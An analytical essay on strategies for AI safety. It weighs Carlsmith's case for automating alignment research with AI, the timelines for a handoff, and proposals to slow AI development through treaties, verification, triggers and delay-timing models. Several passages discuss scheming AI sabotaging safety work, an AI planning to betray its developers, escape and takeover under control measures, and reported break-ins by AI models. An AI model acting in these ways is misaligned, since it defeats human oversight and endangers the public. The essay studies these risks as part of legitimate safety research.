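Carlsmith lists three basic objections to relying on AI labor for safety: people may be unable to evaluate the work, power-seeking AI systems may sabotage it, and AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. He replies to all three, but he mostly defends AI labor that people still supervise, and his replies give much less support to handing the work over to AI.

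Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate experimental alignment research, because they have a good record of judging ordinary science even when no single score can determine its quality. He worries more about evaluating conceptual work, such as overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe. People can evaluate that work only by thinking and arguing, and philosophers and futurists who work this way have long disagreed.

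His solution is to automate the experimental work first. Thousands of AI researchers could then test ways of checking conceptual work, such as having AI systems debate each other, breaking a judgment into smaller ones, or reading a model's internal signals to see whether it is being honest. The experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which AI found training methods for ten known alignment failures, suggest that automating experimental work is becoming practical. Testing the ways of checking conceptual work still has to produce tools that people have reason to trust, and it uses up part of the window. A developer that skipped this testing would hand over strategic and conceptual decisions while still unable to judge them.

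On sabotage, Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do expert research might not be schemers. He wrote in 2025 that the models of the time were probably not scheming, and if expert-level AI arrives soon, it may be built in much the same way. Scheming also requires long-term goals, and an AI doing one part of a research project may need only short-term ones. Some people believe that any AI capable of serious science would reflect on what it wants and turn against its developers, but nobody has shown this.

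Even if the AI is scheming, he would consider using it for a while, under strict conditions. People would have to check its results thoroughly, make sure it wasn't holding back, and prevent it from escaping or manipulating them. The goal would be to learn enough to build AI that doesn't scheme. He finds the idea frightening and says the first response should be to look for another plan. His argument doesn't support handing the work over to AI, because that would remove the checks that make using a scheming AI tolerable.

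He answers the third objection by saying that countermeasures might contain AI that is no better than top human experts. This answer has the same limit, because people no longer rely on those countermeasures under a full handoff. The AI systems run the project, build their own successors and may help design the defenses, so they have the opportunity to take over even if they didn't have it before.

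Carlsmith treats automation and handoff as different milestones. AI could do all the research while people read the results as they came in and stepped in only when they saw a problem. The work wouldn't have to wait for review at every step, but people would sometimes notice a mistake only after the AI had built on it. That risk is worth taking for experiments that a developer can repeat or undo, but not for training a more powerful successor, where a single mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

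### Are the steps in the wrong order?

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues make a more sweeping criticism in *The Compendium*, a long argument about the danger of human extinction from AI. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they say that plans to align AI step by step with the help of AI contain an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely and effectively use AI to align AI. They argue that these plans assume the problem gets solved at some point but don't propose how.

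*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* adds that a company with such a plan has admitted it can't solve the problem itself. It therefore doesn't know how hard the problem is, and it intends to rely on a method nobody has ever used.

OpenAI planned in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher. Mowshowitz's commentary on the plan, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, compared a chain of AI systems, each aligning the next, to a game of telephone, with flaws passing from one system to the next.

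Suppose each generation has a 10 percent chance of going wrong in a way that later ones can't repair. The chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten generations is only 35 percent. But if each generation halves the risk for the next, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, the chance stays above about 81 percent however many generations follow. Mowshowitz's game of telephone corresponds to the first case and Redwood's basin to the second. No experiment has yet shown which applies to AI that works for a long time without people. Even in the second case, about half of the total risk comes from the first generation, which people have to get right themselves.

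*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that the first step is smaller than the critics suggest, because AI at about the human level would start by aligning a system slightly more capable than itself rather than a superintelligence. That is much like the problem people face now. Thousands of fast copies of the most trustworthy researchers could also do more research in a few months than the field has done in its history.

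That answers the worry about the size of each step, but it assumes that the copies are as trustworthy as the people. A 2025 plan on Anthropic's research blog for early AGI (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking) argues that some known technique would probably reveal a dangerous misalignment in time. It also argues that existing training methods can probably align such systems adequately, at least under ideal conditions, which a rushed developer wouldn't have.

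A similar exchange concerns *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, researcher Josh Clymer's proposal for replacing human safety researchers with AI. An AI might do six-month tasks faithfully while planning to betray its developers once they asked it to build its successor. One commenter thought people could learn to detect such a plan more easily than they could ensure that an AI still behaves well in situations very different from its training. If so, testing could remove much of the danger, if there were time for it.

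The wrong-order objection is correct about full handoff, and Redwood in effect accepts it by assuming a good start that already includes an AI that isn't scheming. The objection is weaker against using AI under supervision to reach that point. An AI that people don't trust can still write code for experiments, find flaws in arguments and propose tests, as long as someone checks what it produces. Leahy and colleagues would be right about supervised use too if none of that work were both useful and checkable, but the results from 2026 make this hard to believe for problems where results can be scored reliably.

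### Days, three months and a year

Redwood's figures allow an estimate of the shortest window in which handoff is still a real choice. The window starts when a developer has AI capable enough to take over the work, and ends when waiting longer would be more dangerous than handing it over.

Suppose the AI systems need a month of lead after the handoff. Redwood suggests that a trial could last a fifth as long as the period it prepares for, so this one would take six days. At 50 times human speed, the AI does 300 days' worth of human work in that time, which people then have to review. If they find a problem, the developer repairs the AI in two weeks and runs the trial again. The two weeks and the review times below are assumptions.

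| Time people need for the review | Test once, then hand over | Test, repair and test again |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as long as the work (30 days) | 66 days | 116 days |
| Half as long (150 days) | 186 days | 356 days |
| As long as the work (300 days) | 336 days | 656 days |

A team of reviewers could shorten these times where the work divides easily. Redwood warns that some important tasks don't divide easily, because checking several years' worth of conceptual research could take people many months or even years.

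If the window lasts only days, there isn't time even for the six-day trial. The developer can let an untested AI take charge or wait to be overtaken, and neither is a handoff in any useful sense. A handoff could still work only if people had already tested a slightly weaker AI and had good reason to think the new one would behave the same way. Ajeya Cotra's plan for redirecting AI labor would also fail in a window this short, so handoff has no advantage over it here.

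With three months, a developer can attempt a handoff only once, with time for one test of the AI if the work is easy to review. If the AI fails, the developer must choose between an AI it knows is faulty and a repaired version it has no time to test. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) expects a leading company in roughly this situation, with two to nine months of lead, to aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. The argument from speed is strongest here, because people can't do enough of the work themselves and there is just enough time for a test to change the decision.

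A year is enough to test, repair and test again, unless reviewing the work takes about as long as doing it. The developer could also hand over in stages, starting with experiments that people can repeat and leaving strategy to people until the AI has earned more trust. But full handoff is less necessary with a year available, because supervised AI can get much more done than in a shorter window. In Greenblatt's scheme, a lead of one to three years would require help from the US government. Even that is probably too short for the main alternative to trusting AI, which is to copy human minds into computers so that people can think at machine speed. The *Distillation* estimates that this would take three to five years of massive effort, even with help from powerful AI.

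The time available for handoff may be much shorter than the full window, because handoff has to wait for AI that can also do the conceptual work and make sound strategic decisions. If that AI arrives nine months into a year-long window, the developer has only three months left for handoff. Redwood therefore wants people to improve AI at these skills early, so that it is ready for handoff before its general abilities make it much more dangerous. It also wants them to start building the tests now.

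## Does a short window favour delay?

A rushed handoff makes sense only if nobody can gain more time, and a delay is an attempt to gain it. In the handoff example, a developer that tests its AI, repairs a fault and tests again needs 356 days if reviewing the work takes people half as long as doing it would. With a 90-day window, that developer would be almost nine months short. Holding AI capability still for nine months would close the gap, but faster AI wouldn't, because review and repair take up 314 of the 356 days.

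The same reasoning applies to uses of AI other than handoff, because each takes some calendar time for review, long experiments or persuading other people to act. If the window is too short for those steps, a developer gains little from extra AI labor and has to lengthen the window first. Delay also keeps other choices open, including a later handoff, whereas a developer that hands the work to a misaligned AI may be unable to take it back.

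The argument for delay is weaker when safety work lacks labor rather than time, as in a company that gives safety only a tiny share of its AI labor. A delay also loses part of the time it gains if it lets unused chips pile up. The greatest difficulty is arranging the delay, since a short window leaves little time to do so.

### The case for stopping first

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more pessimistic. They think AI will become too dangerous to use before it can help much with alignment. If so, there is no window at any speed of progress, and slowing down would postpone the danger without creating one. On this view, developers must stop before AI becomes that dangerous, and people must do the alignment research themselves.

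Such a stop would have to last as long as human research takes. The institute's researchers who drafted a treaty for it admit that it would end the United States' lead in AI, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They still favor it because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

The premise looks weaker after the 2026 experiments, in which AI systems found training methods that reduced ten known alignment failures. A defender of the premise can reply that those failures could be scored reliably, while the most important research can't be. But if open-ended research is the only kind with no window for using AI, the better plan is to stop after AI has done the measurable work, rather than before it can do any.

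The choice between stopping and slowing also depends on how long an agreement would hold. A complete halt makes sense if it would last and stronger AI would add little to safety. If the halt is likely to collapse within a decade, people may be better off using that decade to get safety work from gradually stronger AI.

### Agreements run on human time

Technology often advances faster than governments can regulate it, which scholars call the "pacing problem" (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*). Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

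AI could shorten some of the steps needed for a slowdown much more than others. It could draft a treaty in minutes, search for terms that both sides prefer to no deal, and write the software that inspectors use. But legislators would still have to vote, and people would still have to install meters in data centers and inspect them.

Past agreements give a rough idea of how long each step takes. The examples below are New START (the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons), the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear program, the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and the European Union's AI Act. The estimate for AI verification comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

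| Step | How much could AI speed it up? | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating and drafting | A lot, except for leaders' decisions | New START: 1 year. Iran: 20 months from interim to final deal |
| Developing ways to verify compliance | Partly, since equipment needs physical tests | AI data centers: 1 to 2 years (estimate) |
| Ratifying a signed treaty | Hardly | New START: 10 months. Test ban: 2 months |
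| Making and inspecting the first physical changes | Partly | Iran: 6 months |
| Passing a detailed law | Mostly the drafting | EU AI Act: over 3 years |
| Building trust | Hardly | No fixed time |

An agreement that followed New START's schedule and then needed six months for installation would take 28 months. If AI made the negotiation ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 17 months, because the other steps would still take 16. AI could shorten research much more. If people had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest 15 times as fast, 28 months of research would take four and a half months. A one-year window would therefore be long enough for the research but too short for the agreement.

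People can move faster in an emergency. The final talks on the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks, and the treaty came into force within three months. But the negotiators had about five years of earlier talks to build on, and they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

A single government can act quickly at home. In 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such controls keep customers from using a model, but don't by themselves stop the developer from training the next one. They also don't reveal what developers in other countries are doing.

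### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". That number had grown to 1,324 by the time the blogger Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

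The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party. That request fits the mismatch in speed because the slow human steps would happen before anyone needs the result.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count on the day of publication, signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI added that AI might at some point speed up AI development so much that the world would have to control the pace.

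The signatories' comments show how much the wording left open. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping, while another thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A third pointed out that a slowdown coordinated between companies would raise antitrust problems.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the admission that society might need to gain time. But he thought the statement understated the danger, and he objected to using that time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. He considers human security measures futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. His objection follows from the no-window view, because time spent improving countermeasures is wasted if they can't move the threshold at which the window closes.

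Some company leaders soon went further than the statement. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the July break-ins by the company's models had forced it to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company also admitted it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its research staff were by then using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

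By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments on a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), sponsors of state AI laws urged companies to act together without waiting for Washington. They called for a jointly negotiated framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than government could respond.

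### What should trigger a slowdown?

An agreement to slow down "when necessary" is of little use if the parties have to work out what that means during the window. The Institute for Progress tried to make the idea more precise in an August report, proposing that experts decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crosses a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, to defenses, or to spreading existing AI.

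The institute gives examples of possible thresholds, without endorsing any of them:

| Concern | What might count as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| Speed | Models improve by more than a set amount in a given time |
| Hacking | AI finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption |
| Biology | AI helps someone design and make an effective weapon with cheap, commercially available equipment |
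| Misalignment | A model fails a company's internal tests, or incidents cause more than a set amount of harm |

Only the speed threshold directly limits how fast the window passes, and its effect depends heavily on where the government sets it. The institute notes that if the limit only prevented a jump like Claude Mythos Preview's from happening every day, progress could still be much faster than today. Epoch AI estimated that this jump in hacking ability equalled about seven months of ordinary progress. At one such jump a month, AI would cross a window of three years' ordinary progress in about five months. For that window to last two years, developers could make at most one such jump about every five months.

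Other thresholds might come too late. By the time AI can break common encryption, it may already be dangerous enough to close the window in that field. A threshold meant to protect the window has to be set low enough that people can finish responding before AI becomes that dangerous.

There is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. Scientists had called for a rule that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but the criteria for meaningful approval were unclear. Participants in a later two-day workshop, described in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), broadly agreed on two thresholds and four policy recommendations for AI that does AI research on its own.

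The initiative, which started with an $875,000 grant, is trying to work with developers, evaluators and governments to find usable thresholds. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish self-improvement from routine AI development. This is difficult because automation spreads gradually. Engineers already use AI to write most of their code, and there is no clear date at which this becomes AI running the research.

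### Checking what a rival's chips are doing

Rivals also need a way to confirm that the other side has slowed down. The Institute for Progress describes several methods. Meters could record a data center's power use, which follows different patterns when chips are training a model than when they are running one. Inspectors could repeat a small sample of the computations to see whether they match what the owner reported. A trusted AI could read a rival's confidential records, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then wipe its own memory.

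An AI inspector is one of the few ways AI could help build trust faster, since it could check far more than human inspectors and do so without passing on secrets. But both sides would first have to trust the inspector, and the company being inspected might find inputs that fool it. Developers could also disguise training as ordinary use. None of these methods is mature, and the institute estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

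Without better methods, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centers. They could stop AI development but would struggle to slow it selectively, and a shutdown would also take away the computing power that AI safety researchers need. The institute wants a consortium of government and industry to build test equipment, offer prizes for breaking it, and construct one fully verifiable data center as a demonstration.

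### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and stresses that it is recommending the plan, not predicting it. One of its members told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

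Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the plan, explains how it would work. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, since only a few factories can make them, and trace existing chips through sales records. They would move the chips into licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. Companies would keep training AI there under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time.

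Plan A proposes holding AI at about the level of the most brilliant people in the mid-2030s and using it to work on alignment. The AI would stay in secure data centers, where AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor it. The pause would therefore come inside the window instead of before it. This partly answers Carlsmith's concern that a pause gives people time but no better AI labor, because researchers would use much stronger AI than today's during the final years of the delay.

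The plan is to finish the safety work within a decade or two rather than wait indefinitely, because an agreement to delay might not last. START and New START together limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The Iran deal barely lasted two years. If an agreement to delay broke down, it could lead to a race with more chips and better algorithms than before.

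Inspectors can count chips, but people still have to judge whether AI is safe enough to raise the limit. Both governments would want the economic benefits of stronger AI, which gives them a reason to interpret unclear test results favorably. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised an obstacle to reaching a deal at all. The plan seems to assume political leaders will soon see AI as a race to superintelligence with China. Leaders who don't would see no reason to connect AI policy with a deal between the two countries.

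### Would only careful developers slow down?

If the safest companies are the most willing to stop, a voluntary slowdown could put the least careful company in the lead. The world's window for using AI on safety work might then close sooner than if nobody had slowed down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) gives this as the reason a slowdown needs verification.

Domestic law could solve the problem between American companies but not between countries. The Institute for Progress puts the US lead over China at about eight months. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies continued at their ordinary speed, the lead would be gone in about eight months.

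Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) think this overstates the risk, because a US slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. They now suggest it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later, although Plan A puts the international deal first.

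In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power. As AI does more of the research, the US could use that power to run more AI researchers. With p = 0.3, nine times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast. The US could then regain an eight-month lead about nine months after resuming.

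That assumes American companies pool their chips. If four equal companies work separately while China pools its own, each has only 2.25 times China's computing power and advances about 28 percent faster. Regaining eight months would then take more than two years. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed to keep chips out of China. So a short slowdown is less risky for the US than the eight-month figure suggests, but a long one may not be.

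The other worry is a secret project. Under Plan A, inspectors would find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips, they would provide about a six-hundredth of US computing power. At the rate of software progress that Carlsmith cites, a project of that size would need about six years before it could train models as capable as those American developers could train at the start of the pause. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is plausible if software improves more slowly during a pause.

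It is unclear whether China would agree. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Plan A argues that China could still agree because it shares the fear of losing control of AI, and because it is currently behind and would gain from a verified tie. The second incentive would weaken if China caught up, which is a reason for the US to negotiate while it still leads.

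The Institute for Progress also wants to extend the American lead, possibly to more than two years, with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft. A reader of a shorter version by Fist and Khan objected that this seemed to contradict the goal of slowing down. The two goals are compatible if the US extends its lead by holding rivals back rather than by speeding up its own research. But tighter controls could make China less willing to join an agreement.

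### Would the warning come in time?

Evidence that a slowdown is needed will probably appear first inside AI companies, and few laws require them to share it. According to the Institute for Progress, California and New York require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July hacking incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours.

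When AI accelerates progress, capabilities can change more before a report is due. If they advance eight times as fast as before, 72 hours brings as much progress as 24 days used to, and the three months between quarterly reports bring as much as two years did. A schedule that gives regulators plenty of notice today could then leave them with descriptions of systems that companies have already replaced.

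An early trigger also has drawbacks. If governments slow AI down over a false alarm, they delay its benefits, and companies may resist the next request. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends measures that are useful even if the danger never comes, such as fixing software flaws, watching for new pathogens, and giving the government's AI testing center at least $84 million a year.

Waiting for an unmistakable warning could produce worse decisions. Josefely cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so a serious accident might quickly build support for drastic action. The Institute for Progress fears that politicians without a plan would adopt something like a ban on data centers. Such a ban would slow the growth of AI, but the most dangerous research could continue on existing chips.

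### What has to be ready before the window opens

Preparations that take a year or more have to be finished, or nearly so, before the window opens. Governments need equipment or inspectors in the largest data centers. Companies need legal permission to coordinate a slowdown. An official body needs access to companies' internal results, a threshold for acting, and the authority to act. Developers also need a plan for moving chips and staff to safety work on the day capability research slows, or they would spend the first part of the delay deciding how to use it.

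By December 2026, most of this existed only as proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, which means July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Verification technology that takes one to two years to develop would be ready at about the time the law took effect, but would not yet be widely installed.

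If those forecasts are right, a carefully verified slowdown will not be ready when the window opens. Governments would have to gain the first months of delay through cruder measures, such as emergency orders to American companies, an agreement between the few leading developers, and intelligence monitoring of large data centers abroad. They could prepare these measures in months, and use the time gained to finish the meters, inspections and treaty that a longer delay requires.

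## If only a few months can be bought, when should they be spent?

Even the few months that emergency measures might gain can make a handoff safer, so a developer doesn't have to choose between delay and handoff. In the handoff example, testing the AI once and then handing over takes 186 days if review takes half as long as the work, which is too long for a 90-day window. Adding six months would leave enough time, with almost three months to spare, but only if the developer uses them once there is an AI worth testing.

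### Early, in the middle or late

Carlsmith considers what follows if companies and governments will tolerate only a limited slowdown. The window is the natural time for it, because before the window people would have to do most of the safety work themselves, and after it they would depend on AI able to disempower them. He doesn't think the argument is decisive, though.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the total delay can be six months. Inside the window, safety work goes ten times as fast as people alone could manage, and near the window's end it goes 30 times as fast. Without a delay, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, and it halves with every additional amount of safety work that would take people alone 60 months.

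| Where the six months go | Work done, in months at human speed | Remaining risk | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 6 | 37% | 63% |
| Inside the window | 60 | 20% | 80% |
| Near its end | 180 | 5% | 95%, minus the risk of waiting there |

Running such strong AI for longer is itself dangerous. If each extra month near the end carries a risk q of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95 × (1 − q)⁶. When q is about 2.8 percent, this chance is 80 percent, the same as for the middle of the window. If q is any higher, saving all six months for the end is worse than using them in the middle.

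A developer that compared only the amounts of work would accept far more risk, because it would ignore that a catastrophe is much worse than unfinished research. If waiting six months tripled the work, the developer would wait until the risk reached almost 17 percent a month, when the chance of surviving all six months falls to a third. The acceptable risk is also lower when there is less danger to remove. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 10 percent instead of 40, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 0.6 percent a month.

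Developers can also divide the six months. Moving the first month from the middle to the end cuts the remaining risk from 20 percent to 16, which is worthwhile if the monthly risk is below 4.9 percent. Moving the sixth cuts the remaining risk only from 6.3 percent to 5, which is worthwhile if the monthly risk is below 1.4 percent. At a monthly risk of 2.8 percent, spending three months in each place gives an 83 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, better than spending all six in either.

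Nobody could measure the monthly risk this precisely, and a developer near the end of the window wouldn't know exactly when it closed. Since stopping too late leaves people relying on countermeasures that no longer work, while stopping too early loses some months of faster work, it makes sense to use most of the extra months somewhat earlier than the calculation suggests.

Steps that AI can hardly speed up, such as passing a law, are an exception. For these, a month before the window opens is as useful as a month inside it, and the results are ready sooner.

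### Does restraint run out?

Carlsmith doubts that the number of months available is fixed. Early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would get practice at working together, build some of the equipment they need, and come to see a slowdown as a real option. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race until danger is close and slow down only at the last moment. The developers might not slow down in time, and the race would have built up momentum.

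Suppose developers spend two of the six months early, before the window opens. They complete two months' worth of work in that time instead of 20, a loss of 18. They make up the loss if the practice lets them hold out 1.8 months longer inside the window.

Davidson worries about the opposite effect, that people may be less willing to pause again if an early pause produces nothing concrete. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and guesses that a pause could do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now, though he calls his views very tentative and would still prefer an immediate international pause to the current situation.

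Whether slowing AI now reduces the ability to slow it later also depends on the source of the slowdown. *Slowing AI*, an early post on the subject, argues that rules that slow AI now mostly make similar rules more likely later. But a developer that gives up three months of its lead today can't give up those months again. The post therefore recommends methods that preserve the lead. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size holds back only the leaders, while others catch up. Higher computing costs slow everyone about equally, and limits on the spread of research ideas mainly slow the companies behind.

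### The best delay for people alive today

The most detailed attempt to calculate the best delay is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and raise this to 1,400 years, the average if people of every age died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

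A delay gives safety researchers time to reduce that chance, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime, at a rate of 2.5 percent a year in the model. If safety research progresses at a constant rate, the best delay in years is:

best delay = (1 ÷ s) × ln(R × (d + s) ÷ (d − d′))

Here R is the risk of launching today and s is the rate at which research reduces it. The death rate is d = 0.025 before the launch and d′ = 0.0007 after it. A result of zero or less means launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

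| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months | 23 months |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Very slow progress favors an early launch because waiting achieves little, as does very fast progress because researchers soon finish the work.

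A more realistic version lets the rate of safety progress change. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. Progress might be very fast for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and slower after that.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent, halves in the first three months, halves again over the next year, and then falls by only 10 percent a year. The best pause is then 15 months, ending when the risk starts to fall more slowly. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best pause lengthens only to 23 months.

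Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should often move quickly to human-level AI, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. In some versions of the model, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. If nobody knows how risky the system is, setting a fixed launch date is worse than letting test results decide, launching quickly if the system keeps passing and doing more work if it fails. Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, and like Davidson, he worries that pausing too early could discredit later pauses.

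Critics mainly objected to counting only people now alive. One argued that this assumption practically settles the answer, and that existing people themselves care whether humanity continues. The philosopher replied that he doesn't endorse the assumption as a complete view of ethics. He said it might be one part of a better view, and that he had already worked out in earlier papers what follows from counting future generations.

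The best delay depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the goal is for humanity to survive, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year. Each year of waiting then does a twenty-fifth as much harm as in the model. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 29 years.

Other readers pointed out that the model leaves out futures worse than death, and that ordinary medicine might also slow aging. If it did, people could wait longer for superintelligence.

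The model's assumptions about the pause are also optimistic. Its main version assumes that AI is dangerous only at launch and harmless while researchers study it. One variation doubles the death rate during the pause, which adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk a month. That is a small risk to assign to an AI that might be able to take over, especially after the break-ins of July 2026. If human-level AI is already past the end of the window, pausing at that stage is too late to be safe. The advice to go fast and then pause therefore needs to place the pause at a point where countermeasures can still contain the AI, which may be well before the system is ready to launch.

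### Slowing by degrees

Developers could show restraint without stopping completely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra imagined many small pauses and changes of direction while developers moved AI labor from capability research to safety. She thought it could even be worth making AI somewhat more capable during this time, if the resulting AI was much better at biodefense and still controllable.

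Moving AI labor off capability research slows that research by a smaller percentage than the share of labor moved. If p, which measures how strongly extra researchers raise the pace, is 0.3, a company that cuts this labor by 90 percent improves its software half as fast as before. In the formula Cotra later used, where labor and chips for experiments matter equally, the pace falls to about a third. Under that formula, to make one year of software progress take ten years by moving labor alone, the company could leave only 1 percent of the labor on capability research. If it also moved chips, it could leave 10 percent of each.

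Even the smaller slowdown could greatly help safety work. Suppose safety's share of the AI labor rises from 10 percent to 91 percent, leaving capability research with a tenth of what it had. If capability progress then slows to half its pace, safety researchers get nine times as much labor for twice as long. People would then have to review about 18 times as much work, or find a way to review less of it.

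An example supports Cotra's preference for a slow rise over a stop and restart. Suppose the transition takes ten doublings of effective compute, which would normally happen over a year. If developers stretch it evenly over ten years, people have a year to adjust to each doubling. If developers stop for nine years and then continue at the old pace, people spend nine years with the same AI and then get about five weeks for each doubling. Davidson also leans toward slowing down rather than stopping when the total delay is the same, because slowing down lets developers fix alignment problems as they appear.

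Six extra months would stretch the one-year transition to 18 months, or about eight weeks per doubling. Developers could spend more of that time on the later doublings, when AI gets more done per month, as long as the risk stayed acceptable. The main drawback of slowing down is that it is harder to verify than a complete stop.

### Are the first months worth the most?

The philosopher William MacAskill and the former cryptography researcher Wei Dai disagree about how the value of a delay changes with its length. They were discussing problems other than AI takeover, such as the concentration of power and AI welfare, but the same reasoning applies to alignment.

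MacAskill thinks each added month is worth less than the one before. If value grows with the logarithm of the time available, every doubling is worth the same. Stretching a software-driven takeoff from six months to a year would then do as much good as stretching it from 10 years to 20, and would be far easier. He suspects that value levels off even faster, because researchers usually solve the easier parts first and can do no better than solve a problem completely. Even a short delay would also keep events from catching people by surprise.

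Under the logarithmic rule, an extra six months helps most when the window is shortest. It lengthens a three-month window by 1.6 doublings, to nine months, but a one-year window by only 0.6.

Dai gives three reasons why longer delays could be worth more per month. First, several problems may all need solving before the future can go well. Second, a long pause might give people time to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation of researchers would then work faster. Third, humanity might reach a point where it understands enough to make good decisions about AI, which would make the last bit of progress before that point very valuable.

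He illustrates the first reason with a formula in which the chance of solving one problem starts at 50 percent and the chance of failure halves with every ten units of time. If the units are years, and four such problems are independent, the chances are:

| Years of delay | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

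For a single problem, the second decade helps half as much as the first, but for all four, it adds 27 percentage points, slightly more than the first decade's 25.

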